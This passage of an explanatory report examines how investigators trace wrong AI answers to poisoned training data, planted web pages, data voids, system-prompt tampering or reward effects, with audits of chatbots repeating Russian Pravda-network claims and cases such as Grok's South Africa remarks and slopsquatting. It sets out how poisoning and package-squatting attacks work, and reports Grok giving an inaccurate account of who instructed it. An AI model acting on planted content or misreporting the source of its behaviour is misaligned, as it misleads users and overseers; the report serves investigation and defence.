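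RAGOrigin and CodeTracer also rely on users to report errors honestly. A malicious user could report a correct answer as wrong, hoping the tool would flag an accurate document and the operator would delete it. Both teams recommend that a person check such reports.

### How much a positive triage result proves

The value of a triage test depends on how common poisoning is among the errors it examines. Suppose one error in 1,000 comes from poisoning, and an investigator runs the FLForensics triage test on 100,000 errors. The test flags 96 of the 100 errors that come from poisoning, but it also flags 2% of the 99,900 ordinary errors, or 1,998. Only 96 of the 2,094 flagged errors, about 4.6%, come from poisoning.

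If one error in 10 comes from poisoning, the same test is much more informative. It flags 9,600 planted errors and 1,800 ordinary ones, so about 84% of the flagged errors are planted. The general formula is:

chance that a flagged error is planted = 0.96 × b ÷ (0.96 × b + 0.02 × (1 − b))

Here b is the share of all errors caused by poisoning. The table also gives results for a false positive rate of 9%, which the trial was too small to rule out.

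| Share of errors caused by poisoning | Flagged errors that are planted, with 2% false positives | With 9% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 54% |

The test is better at ruling poisoning out than at confirming it. If one error in 1,000 comes from poisoning, then at the reported rates an error the test doesn't flag has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of being planted. If one error in 10 comes from poisoning, the chance is about 1 in 220. This applies only to targeted attacks, since the test fails on untargeted ones.

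These percentages come from a small image model, so they can't be used to judge a chatbot's answer. The share of chatbot errors caused by poisoning is unknown and probably varies a great deal. An investigator looking at one odd answer about a rare drug should start with a low estimate of the chance that poisoning caused it. A much higher estimate is reasonable if hundreds of new websites have just published the same wrong dose.

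### From the data to its author

A tool that finds exactly the right data may still not identify the person responsible. FLForensics comes closest, because it identifies a contributor instead of a document. But Jia and colleagues note that a malicious contributor may be either a fake one the attacker created or a genuine one the attacker has taken over. If an intruder took control of a hospital's computers, FLForensics would correctly identify the hospital as the source of the poison, although its staff were victims of the attack.

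Rose and colleagues also trace poisoned data to its contributor, partly because showing which records were responsible could reveal private information. Their system ranks contributors by suspicion and lists those who score above a threshold. They warn that a false accusation could have legal consequences for an innocent contributor, so they try to keep false positives very rare.

Public data is harder to trace because people copy it. An attacker can put insecure code in a public repository and artificially boost its popularity, and other programmers may then reuse the code in good faith. CodeTracer could flag the copies as well as the original. The file dates might show which came first, but the account name on the oldest file may not reveal who was using the account.

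If a tool led the clinic's staff to a page uploaded from a pharmacist's account, they would still need login records and a conversation with the pharmacist to rule out a typing error or a stolen password.

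## Audits of public chatbots: the dispute over Russian propaganda

Researchers outside an AI company usually have less evidence than the clinic's staff. They can question a public chatbot and read its answers and any sources it cites, but they cannot see its training data or search logs. In 2025 two groups questioned chatbots about claims from the same Russian websites and disagreed about why the chatbots repeated them. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, blamed a deliberate campaign to corrupt AI systems. A team based mainly at the universities of Manchester and Bern blamed data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover.

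### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies in dozens of languages. It is separate from the older site Pravda.ru. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024 and named its administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that by early 2025 the network was using 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles a year.

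Few people read the network's sites. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the sites were meant for the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI training, a tactic it called "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

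There is other evidence of intent. Viginum found that the network deliberately uses techniques to rank higher in search results. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan was not speaking for TigerWeb, but his remark shows that people in Russian propaganda circles had the idea of influencing AI this way.

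Investigators can therefore name a company and a plausible motive, but they know much less about whether the network's articles changed what chatbots say and, if so, how.

### NewsGuard's figure of 33%

On 6 March 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported NewsGuard's test of ten leading chatbots. The test used 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, with three prompts for each claim, which gave 450 answers. An "innocent" prompt asked neutrally about the claim, a "leading" prompt assumed that it was true, and a "malign" prompt tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no useful response in 18.22%.

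NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. The report also describes how a campaign could saturate training data with false text. These are two different attacks, retrieval poisoning and data poisoning, and the audit did not test them separately.

Some of NewsGuard's examples almost certainly came through search. One chatbot said that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. The article appeared only two weeks before NewsGuard published its audit, too recently to have been in the model's original training data.

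Most of the false answers are harder to explain. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55%) were false, but only 56 linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. At least 95 false answers therefore had no such link, partly because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. Other chatbots may have learned the claim in training, accepted it from the prompt, or found it on another site, since the Pravda network mostly copies its material.

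NewsGuard's audit also covered only claims the network had spread, so it can't show whether chatbots repeat those claims more often than other recent falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of false claims drawn from the news in general. The models and claims were different, but the similar rate suggests that much of the 33% could come from a general weakness with recent falsehoods.

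Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?*, an opinion piece by the Manchester and Bern researchers, criticised the audit on other grounds. NewsGuard had not released its full set of prompts, so nobody could repeat the test. Two-thirds of the prompts presented a falsehood as fact or tried to provoke one. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. These are good reasons not to read 33% as the share of answers that would be false for an ordinary user, but they do not show what caused the false answers.

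### The Manchester and Bern audit

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) set out to test the two explanations against each other. They reasoned that chatbots should cite the Pravda network in response to many kinds of question if grooming had worked, but only for obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered if data voids were responsible.

The researchers wrote 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that major outlets had debunked, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories. For each question, they requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources. On 22 April 2025 they put all 13 to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. To allow for random variation, they used four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers in total.

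Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but in only four of those did they use the links to support the claim. In the other 30, they mostly called the claim unverified, described the reports as conflicting or connected the claim with disinformation. Only one answer identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

All 34 citations came from five of the 13 questions, and each of the five drew them from only one chatbot.

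| Question | Chatbot | Answers citing Pravda, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Azov fighters burn an effigy of Trump? | Grok-2 | 6 |
| Did a Ukrainian defence official steal $46 million? | Copilot | 8 |
| Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | Copilot | 8 |
| Are there NATO facilities, mercenaries, officers and instructors in Odesa? | Copilot | 8 |
| Does the Pentagon supervise 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia? | Copilot | 4 |

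None of the three questions about well-known claims led to a Pravda citation. The most persuasive comparison is between two nearly identical questions. Copilot cited Pravda all eight times when the team asked about American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, but never when they asked about ones in Ukraine. Reliable outlets have debunked the Ukrainian story many times and written far less about the Armenian one.

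Apart from that pair, the statistical evidence is weaker than one would expect from 416 answers. The paper reports a significant effect for the questions that matched Pravda stories. But eight instances of one chatbot usually answer a question the same way, so they are not eight independent tests. When each question is counted once, five of the ten narrower questions led to Pravda citations and none of the three general ones did. If the kind of question made no difference, there would still be about a 20% chance that none of the three general ones led to Pravda citations.

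### Why the citations don't rule out grooming

Even a much larger study that found the same pattern would not rule out a successful campaign. Planted pages compete with thousands of reliable articles on whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, but with few on an obscure subject. A propagandist who tried to influence chatbots on every topic would therefore probably succeed first on the obscure ones, producing the same pattern that the data-void explanation predicts.

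Propagandists can create a data void themselves, as pranksters have done to AI search tools. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 pilot killed by a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Russian state media had invented the pilot, and several chatbots repeated the story. No reliable outlet had covered the supposed death, so until the Danish military denied the story, a search for the pilot could find little except the false reports.

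Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that this one does. The Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a network looking for voids would presumably be more selective. That is a fair point about strategy, but a network that republishes indiscriminately in dozens of languages will sometimes be the only source on a subject by accident. If its operators meant to mislead AI systems, this would still be poisoning, even if it was poorly targeted.

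The question "grooming or data void?" therefore poses a false choice, much as "hallucination or poisoning?" does. Grooming is deliberate, and a data void is a condition that helps it work, so an answer about Armenian laboratories could involve both.

### Search and training were not separated

All four chatbots could search the web, and each determined when to do so. A link to a Pravda page is good evidence that a search found the page, but it provides little evidence about training, and Alyukov and colleagues define grooming as an attack on training data. A model that had learned a planted falsehood in training could repeat it without citing a source.

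The rival predictions were tested on the 34 citations, not on the 21 false answers. Seventeen of the false answers used no Pravda link to support the claim, and 14 of those 17 came from Gemini, which never cited the network at all. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed. There is weak evidence of guessing, because two instances of Gemini disagreed on 17% of the questions on average, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots.

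The paper offers two reasons for thinking that hallucination was not the main cause. The chatbots did not invent web addresses, as they often do when they lack information, and several of them supported the same false claims. This agreement is weak evidence because the questions already contained the claims. Two chatbots that guess "yes" when asked whether Zelensky banned Truth Social will agree without drawing on the same source.

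Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and say they cannot fully rule out hallucination. They also warn that the results may not hold for other models or topics. In a brief extra test in the United Kingdom, Grok-3 supported false claims in 10% of its answers, while Grok-2 had supported none there. The paper's subtitle, which states that the references "reflect information gaps, not manipulation", is less cautious than these caveats. The evidence is stronger that in April 2025 these four chatbots rarely endorsed the claims when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

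### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

Differences in method explain much of the gap. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and six of ten chatbots accepted the false premise. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and none of the 32 answers they received cited Pravda. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a false claim cautiously as misinformation, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.

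The timing of the audits may also have affected their results. By April, a chatbot that searched for the Truth Social story could find NewsGuard's own debunking of it and press coverage of the March report. The first audit may therefore have helped fill the data voids it was measuring.

Andreyeva, in *Taming the Machines*, argues that the two studies are compatible, since planted claims are most effective where other information is scarce. Andreyeva also tested the chatbot Perplexity on a new example, a Pravda-network story from November 2025 claiming that investigators had found jewels stolen from the Louvre at the home of a friend of Zelensky. Perplexity confirmed the story, but a week later called it an unverified rumour. Such a quick change is more likely to have come from new search results than from new training, though a single test cannot establish the cause.

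### NewsGuard's reply

NewsGuard accepts that data voids exist. Its co-chief executive, Crovitz, blamed them in a commentary titled *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*. Sadeghi argues that Russia deliberately exploits these voids to corrupt the information that AI systems use, and that what looks like an isolated hallucination is the result of this effort.

Sadeghi supports this with a May 2025 audit, in which some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, now linking to other Russian propaganda sources. Sadeghi concludes that blocking the network's domains is not enough once a false story has spread through the web. That seems right as advice to developers. But the audit also makes it harder to blame the Pravda network for the March result, because the chatbots evidently did not need its pages to repeat such claims.

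NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI companies a service, FAILSafe, that supplies debunked claims and lists of propaganda sites. This is another reason to want the full set of prompts, though it doesn't make NewsGuard's findings wrong.

### Audits that asked broader questions

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, used broader questions. For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about five subjects connected with the war in Ukraine, such as peace talks and refugees. It asked three versions of each question in five languages and collected 300 answers. About 18% of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for "malicious" ones, which demanded evidence for a fixed opinion.

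Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network. This fits the Manchester and Bern result, because ISD asked about general subjects rather than particular Pravda stories. ISD counted sources rather than false answers, and a chatbot can cite RT, the Russian state broadcaster, for something true or repeat a falsehood without citing a source. The study did not separate the effects of search from those of training, and Maristany de las Casas says limited access to data makes it impossible to assess whether large-scale grooming is happening.

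In July 2026 NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by actors aligned with them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For comparison, NPR looked up the same questions on ordinary search engines, which failed to challenge a false story more often than the chatbots did. AI answers and search results linked to state-aligned sites at broadly similar rates, as one would expect if chatbots mostly pass on what a search finds.

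NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. A data void can therefore affect a model's answers through training as well as through search.

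### A sudden rise in one chatbot's errors

An earlier NewsGuard audit shows that a change in a chatbot's answers reveals little about what caused the change. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) tested Anthropic's chatbot on ten recent pro-Kremlin claims. Claude repeated a false claim in three of 20 answers to innocent or leading prompts, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such sources in 4% of answers to similar prompts.

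If the true rate were still 4%, three or more such answers in 20 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and more often if the two prompts about each claim tended to fail together. So the rise is probably real, but three answers are not much evidence.

Marchl and colleagues discuss two possible explanations. People in the industry speculated that Anthropic had reduced the effort Claude puts into each answer because of heavy demand. The other possibility is that the Pravda sites climbed in search results. Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a nonprofit that audits algorithms, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the network often link to it, and that search engines may treat those links as a sign of importance. If he is right, journalists who warned about the network helped chatbots find it. NewsGuard did not confirm either explanation, and both could be true without any change in what Claude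 learned in training.

### Audits with search turned off

*These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes a benchmark that the Estonian Language Institute released in June 2026. It ranks dozens of models on how well they avoid taking positions that Russia promotes. The Decoder reports that the models had no web search or other tools during the test, which rules out search results as a way for propaganda to reach their answers. Anthropic's models took the top places, and models from the French company Mistral ranked in the bottom third.

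A poor score in this test must come from the model rather than from a search. But the model might have learned false claims from planted pages or from sincere believers, or it might have had too little training in challenging a false premise.

Guessing how a model was trained from its answers can lead to the wrong conclusion. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models fine-tuned differently from the same base. They asked each model in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten disputed wartime claims. When asked in Russian, the model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. Someone who saw only those answers could easily have mistaken one model for the other.

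### Looking for propaganda in the training data

The Pravda network's pages have reached at least one important source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counted them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from the network. A year later it held about 40,000 in English alone, still a tiny share of an archive that adds roughly 2 billion items in each release.

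These dates make training an unlikely explanation for most of NewsGuard's March 2025 result. A model trained on Common Crawl before November 2024 could have learned from very few of the network's pages. But the network had older domains, AI companies also run their own crawlers, and the same stories appeared on other Russian sites.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had memorised Pravda articles, because the training data for the open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, end in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. Instead, it gave the model the opening of a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the same method failed with another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000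 of its pages.

A page can therefore be in the archive without leaving a detectable trace in a model. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future answers, a stronger claim than its tests support. DFRLab also relies on the 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, who did not try to plant believable falsehoods.

Waight, Yang and colleagues came much closer to connecting training data with answers in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026). They studied Chinese state media. In CulturaX, an open collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched state-coordinated material. They then further trained an open 13-billion-parameter model on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government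 than the original model's.

That experiment shows that the added text had an effect, because the team could compare the same model before and after adding it. They could not do this with commercial models. Those models completed 3–10% of distinctive phrases from state media, and human judges rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Messing, a member of the team, later found that newer models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates. Together these results make it likely that state media affected the commercial models through training.

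The evidence does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated the AI companies' models (Fortune, 2026), so it does not show poisoning. The state wrote or curated this material to influence people. It counts as data pollution rather than poisoning unless someone also meant it to mislead AI systems.

### What only the developer could check

An outside auditor can measure how often a chatbot repeats particular claims on a given date, how the wording or language changes the result, and which pages the chatbot cites. A better audit would also match obscure false claims that the Pravda network had spread with equally obscure ones it had not, and ask chatbots about both with search on and off. If the chatbots repeated the Pravda claims more often than the others only when search was on, that would suggest retrieval was the cause. If they also did so with search off, training would become a more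 likely explanation.

The developer could check its logs to see whether the chatbot searched the web for a given answer, which pages the search returned and which passages entered the context. It could then remove the Pravda page and ask the question again, as the tools for tracing retrieved documents do. If the chatbot answered without searching, the developer could look for the claim in the training data.

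Some developers already check for the Pravda network before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers filtered out websites under EU sanctions, including the network. They can say which of these domains they removed. Someone questioning ChatGPT or Gemini from outside has no comparable list, and if an answer repeats a Pravda story without a link, they have no source to check.

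## Case reports: wrong outputs whose cause was found

The causes of some well-known errors were found because someone had the evidence and published it. Usually this was the developer or the person who had planted the falsehood, though sometimes the system linked to the page it had used. These cases are not a representative sample of AI errors, because reporters are far more likely to cover a search engine that recommends eating glue than one that gives a plausible but wrong dose.

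### Glue on pizza

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, short AI-written answers above its search results. One of them suggested mixing "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce" to stop cheese from sliding off a pizza. Fortune (2024) reported that the advice seemed to come from a joke someone had posted on the discussion site Reddit 11 years earlier.

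Google at first said only that such mistakes came from "extremely rare queries", according to The Daily Dot. Popular Science's *Google’s AI Overview tells you to eat glue* reports that some people blamed the decision to train the model on Reddit posts. This was a reasonable guess, since Google had recently agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for content to train its AI.

Google's blog post *AI Overviews*, published soon afterwards, gave a different cause. The system searches the web and writes its answer from the top results, which in some cases included sarcastic forum posts. Google added that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", meaning make things up. Its account of the glue answer is credible, because Google can see what its own system retrieved and other people had already found the old joke. Outsiders can't easily check the broader claim about hallucination.

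The joke's age rules out poisoning because, as The Daily Dot pointed out, nobody could have written it to fool an AI tool that did not yet exist. But in February 2024, after the deal with Google, other Reddit users discussed feeding fake posts to AI. If one of them had posted the same joke that month, Google could have given the same answer, and the cause would have been poisoning.

Google also explained why an AI Overview had linked to satire when answering the question "How many rocks should I eat?" The question fell into a data void, since almost nobody had asked it before and few pages covered the subject. One of those pages was a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website.

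Many of the screenshots people shared that week were fake. Some showed answers about smoking during pregnancy that Google says never appeared. An investigator who starts from a screenshot should therefore check that the system produced the answer, but even a successful check can mislead. 9to5Google reported that AI Overviews later repeated the glue advice, this time using news coverage of the original mistake. Someone who began investigating then would have found a real source, but not the source of the first answer.

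### Donald Trump's death from rabies

In June 2026 Search Assist, DuckDuckGo's AI answer feature, stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June and that JD Vance had died of it too. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The question in the published screenshot was "when did trump die of rabies", which assumed that he had died.

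Reports differed on what to call the error. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, blamed a mixture of hallucinated connections and a coordinated attack. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* called the same answer both a striking example of hallucination and the result of data poisoning. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributed it to hallucination influenced by poisoned training data.

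The evidence points to retrieval instead. DuckDuckGo says that Search Assist writes its answers from web pages and links to one or two of them. The answer repeated details from the article it linked to, which was less than three weeks old. DuckDuckGo also corrected the answer without any sign of retraining a model, which would have been difficult because its AI tools run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral.

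The false story began on r/poisonai, a Reddit forum with about 45,000 members who post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. Their favourite claim was that Vance had died of rabies. Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* (2026) describes WKNA49 as a site that imitates a local newsroom, and reports that several of its articles copy jokes from the forum. Tom's Guide took the site for an official news channel. The AI assistant in the Brave browser also repeated the claim about Vance.

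DuckDuckGo described its tool as "deliberately tricked". That fits the Reddit users, whose aim is clear from their forum's name, so this is a good example of retrieval poisoning. But whoever ran WKNA49 may have wanted to fool AI systems too, or may only have wanted to attract visitors with copied material.

In August 2026, according to OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026), malicious edits to Wikipedia led Google to display a false report of Sam Altman's death. Wikipedia's public edit history usually shows when a false sentence appeared and which account added it. A similar doubt remains about whether the vandal wanted to fool Google's software or just Wikipedia's readers, because the history does not show this.

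### Two falsehoods whose authors confessed

In February 2026 the BBC technology journalist Germain revealed that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were praising his hot dog eating because he had published a made-up web page. The security expert Bruce Schneier discussed the stunt in a post titled *Poisoning AI Training Data*, but the page had reached the chatbots through web search. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain also described AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study the product's maker had put online. A company that does this has a much stronger motive than a journalist to keep quiet about it.

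Publicity about wrong answers helps users but can destroy the evidence of what caused them. The chatbots' answers changed after the story came out. Gizmodo found that Google's AI now said it knew of no prominent technology journalists who ate hot dogs competitively, and that ChatGPT had apparently dropped the claim too. NPR told Microsoft about search questions that had produced false AI summaries, and those questions no longer produce any summary.

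Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a more careful test by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg. Her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and, in early 2024, published two blog posts and two research reports about it, full of obvious jokes such as thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing the condition as real.

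The invented name makes the evidence stronger. Some answers used it in response to questions that mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. A chatbot asked what bixonimania is might guess at a definition, but it could hardly have guessed the name, which must have come from the team's texts or from something that repeated them.

It is less certain whether the chatbots got the falsehood from training data or from search. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how training data shapes a model, but a few months is a short time to collect new text, train a model and release it. Search seems more likely for at least some of the answers, but even someone who has planted a falsehood may not know how it reached a chatbot.

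### Grok's remarks about South Africa

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. In an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. Grok answered and then went on to discuss attacks on white farmers.

Grok gave the first explanation, telling a user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. xAI then announced that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed the company's usual review.

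The two explanations agree that there was an instruction but differ on who was responsible for it. Grok could read the instruction in its context, but the context may not have shown who wrote it or whether the company had approved it. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour can therefore give an investigator a useful lead on how a wrong answer came about but be unreliable about who was responsible.

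The pattern of errors also suggested that an instruction was the cause. The same subject came up in answers to unrelated questions for only a few hours, which is much too short for a developer to retrain the model and then undo the change by retraining it again. Under the definitions used here, this was not data poisoning, because the model had learned nothing new.

Only xAI had the record of changes to the prompt, and it did not publicly name the person who made this change. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. IT-Online reported that xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident. Outsiders can now look for suspicious instructions, provided the published text matches the prompt in use.

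### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Early in 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) reported that nearly two dozen scientific articles contained the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" or a close variant. People who look for scientific fraud treated it as a "fingerprint" of paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers, but the publisher Elsevier said it was content with the wording in one of the articles.

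Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to errors in AI training data. According to the summary in the AI Incident Database (*Incident 1044*), scanning scientific papers from the 1950s merged unrelated words, and a later mistake in translation between Farsi and English produced the same phrase again. Tests suggested that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could all reproduce it.

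This is data pollution, since nobody intended to mislead a model. The original suspicion could still be right, because a paper mill could have used one of these models to write its papers. The phrase alone doesn't show whether a particular author used a chatbot, copied another article or relied on a bad translation.

The tests show that the models had learned the phrase, but not which copies they learned it from. The old papers are public, but most of the training data is not, and The Conversation reports that copyright takedowns have hindered outsiders' attempts to reconstruct that data. Filtering out the phrase before training would be an imperfect remedy, because it would also remove articles that explain the error.

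### OpenAI's goblins

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the unusually detailed investigation that found the cause.

Most of the goblins in ChatGPT's answers appeared when users had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which added its own system prompt. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This counted against another possible explanation, a general fashion on the internet, which should have affected all of ChatGPT's answers fairly evenly.

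The company then compared training answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the scoring system meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. OpenAI also tracked the habit during training and found that it grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

OpenAI attributes this spread to a feedback loop. Training rewarded the creature metaphors, so the model wrote more of them, and some of its answers then became training examples. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

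The evidence is strong but incomplete, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data but does not report how a model trained after those changes behaved. GPT-5.5 had already started training when the company found the cause, so OpenAI gave its coding assistant, Codex, an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that an outsider spotted this instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation. Readers could tell from the instruction that OpenAI knew about the habit, but they could not tell what had caused it.

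Nobody had planted the strange behaviour, but an outsider could also have mistaken it for a backdoor, because a particular prompt made it much more common, as a trigger would.

### The cases compared

| Output | An early or rival explanation | Cause | Main evidence | Who held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glue on pizza | Training on Reddit posts | A retrieved joke | The search results and the date of the joke | Google; the joke was public |
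| Trump's death from rabies | Hallucination, poisoned training data or both | A retrieved article that built on planted jokes | The links in the answer and the Reddit posts | The public |
| The hot-dog champion | Poisoned training data | A planted web page | The journalist's own account | The journalist |
| Bixonimania | A guess at the meaning of an unknown word | Planted posts and reports; route uncertain | Answers that supplied the invented name unprompted | The researchers and users |
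| Grok on South Africa | An order from xAI, according to Grok | An unauthorised change to the system prompt | The record of prompt changes | xAI |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Paper mills | Scanning and translation errors that models learned | Old papers and tests of models | The public; developers held the training data |
| Goblins | A fashion on the internet | A reward during training | Usage figures, reward scores and fine-tuning data | OpenAI |

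Outsiders were best able to trace a wrong answer when it came with links or an unusual phrase to search for. The clinic's "50 mg" has no links, and the figure is too common to trace by searching because it appears on many pages about other drugs. Nobody appears to have confirmed any of the causes in the table by retraining a model without the suspect data.

### When a model's guess becomes someone else's attack

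An attacker can also exploit a model's spontaneous errors. Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI and npm. AI assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can ask an assistant common programming questions, collect the names it invents, and register malicious packages under those names. A programmer who follows the assistant's advice then installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

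The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly, and they often do. According to the security company Socket, a study by Spracklen and colleagues found that 58% of the invented names came up more than once in ten runs. Nesbitt (2025), in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion*, says 43% appeared consistently. These names are further evidence that a consistent answer can still be a hallucination.

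In this attack, the attacker exploits an ordinary hallucination to cause harm. They don't need to change the model or plant any text for it to read. Removing the malicious package would protect programmers from it, but the model would keep recommending the name. Fixing the model would not help anyone who had already installed the package.

An investigator can sometimes distinguish hallucination from data poisoning by comparing dates. If a saved conversation shows the assistant recommending the package before anyone had registered it, the model probably invented the name. If the registration came first, the assistant might have learned the name from the attacker's own advertising. Registry logs can also provide evidence, because they record failed attempts to install packages that don't exist. Nesbitt warns that attackers could use the same logs to choose names, and reports that people have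 called the logs "toxic waste".

Despite its title, TechRadar's *"Slopsquatting" attacks are using AI-hallucinated names resembling popular libraries to spread malware* reported no confirmed attacks at the time of publication. The repeated hallucinated names show that the attack is feasible, but not how often anyone has carried it out.

### Which tests to run, and in what order

These cases suggest that investigators should first collect the evidence that disappears soonest. Search results and system prompts can change within hours, whereas a developer can keep training data for years. Before testing anything, an investigator should save the full answer, the exact question, the date, the model's name and any links. The tests below are ordered roughly by the resources they require, from least to most.

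1. **Repeat the question.** Anyone can do this. The investigator should use the original wording in a new conversation each time and count the errors. Ten attempts may not be enough, because an error that appears in 5% of answers has about a 60% chance of not appearing in ten. It takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

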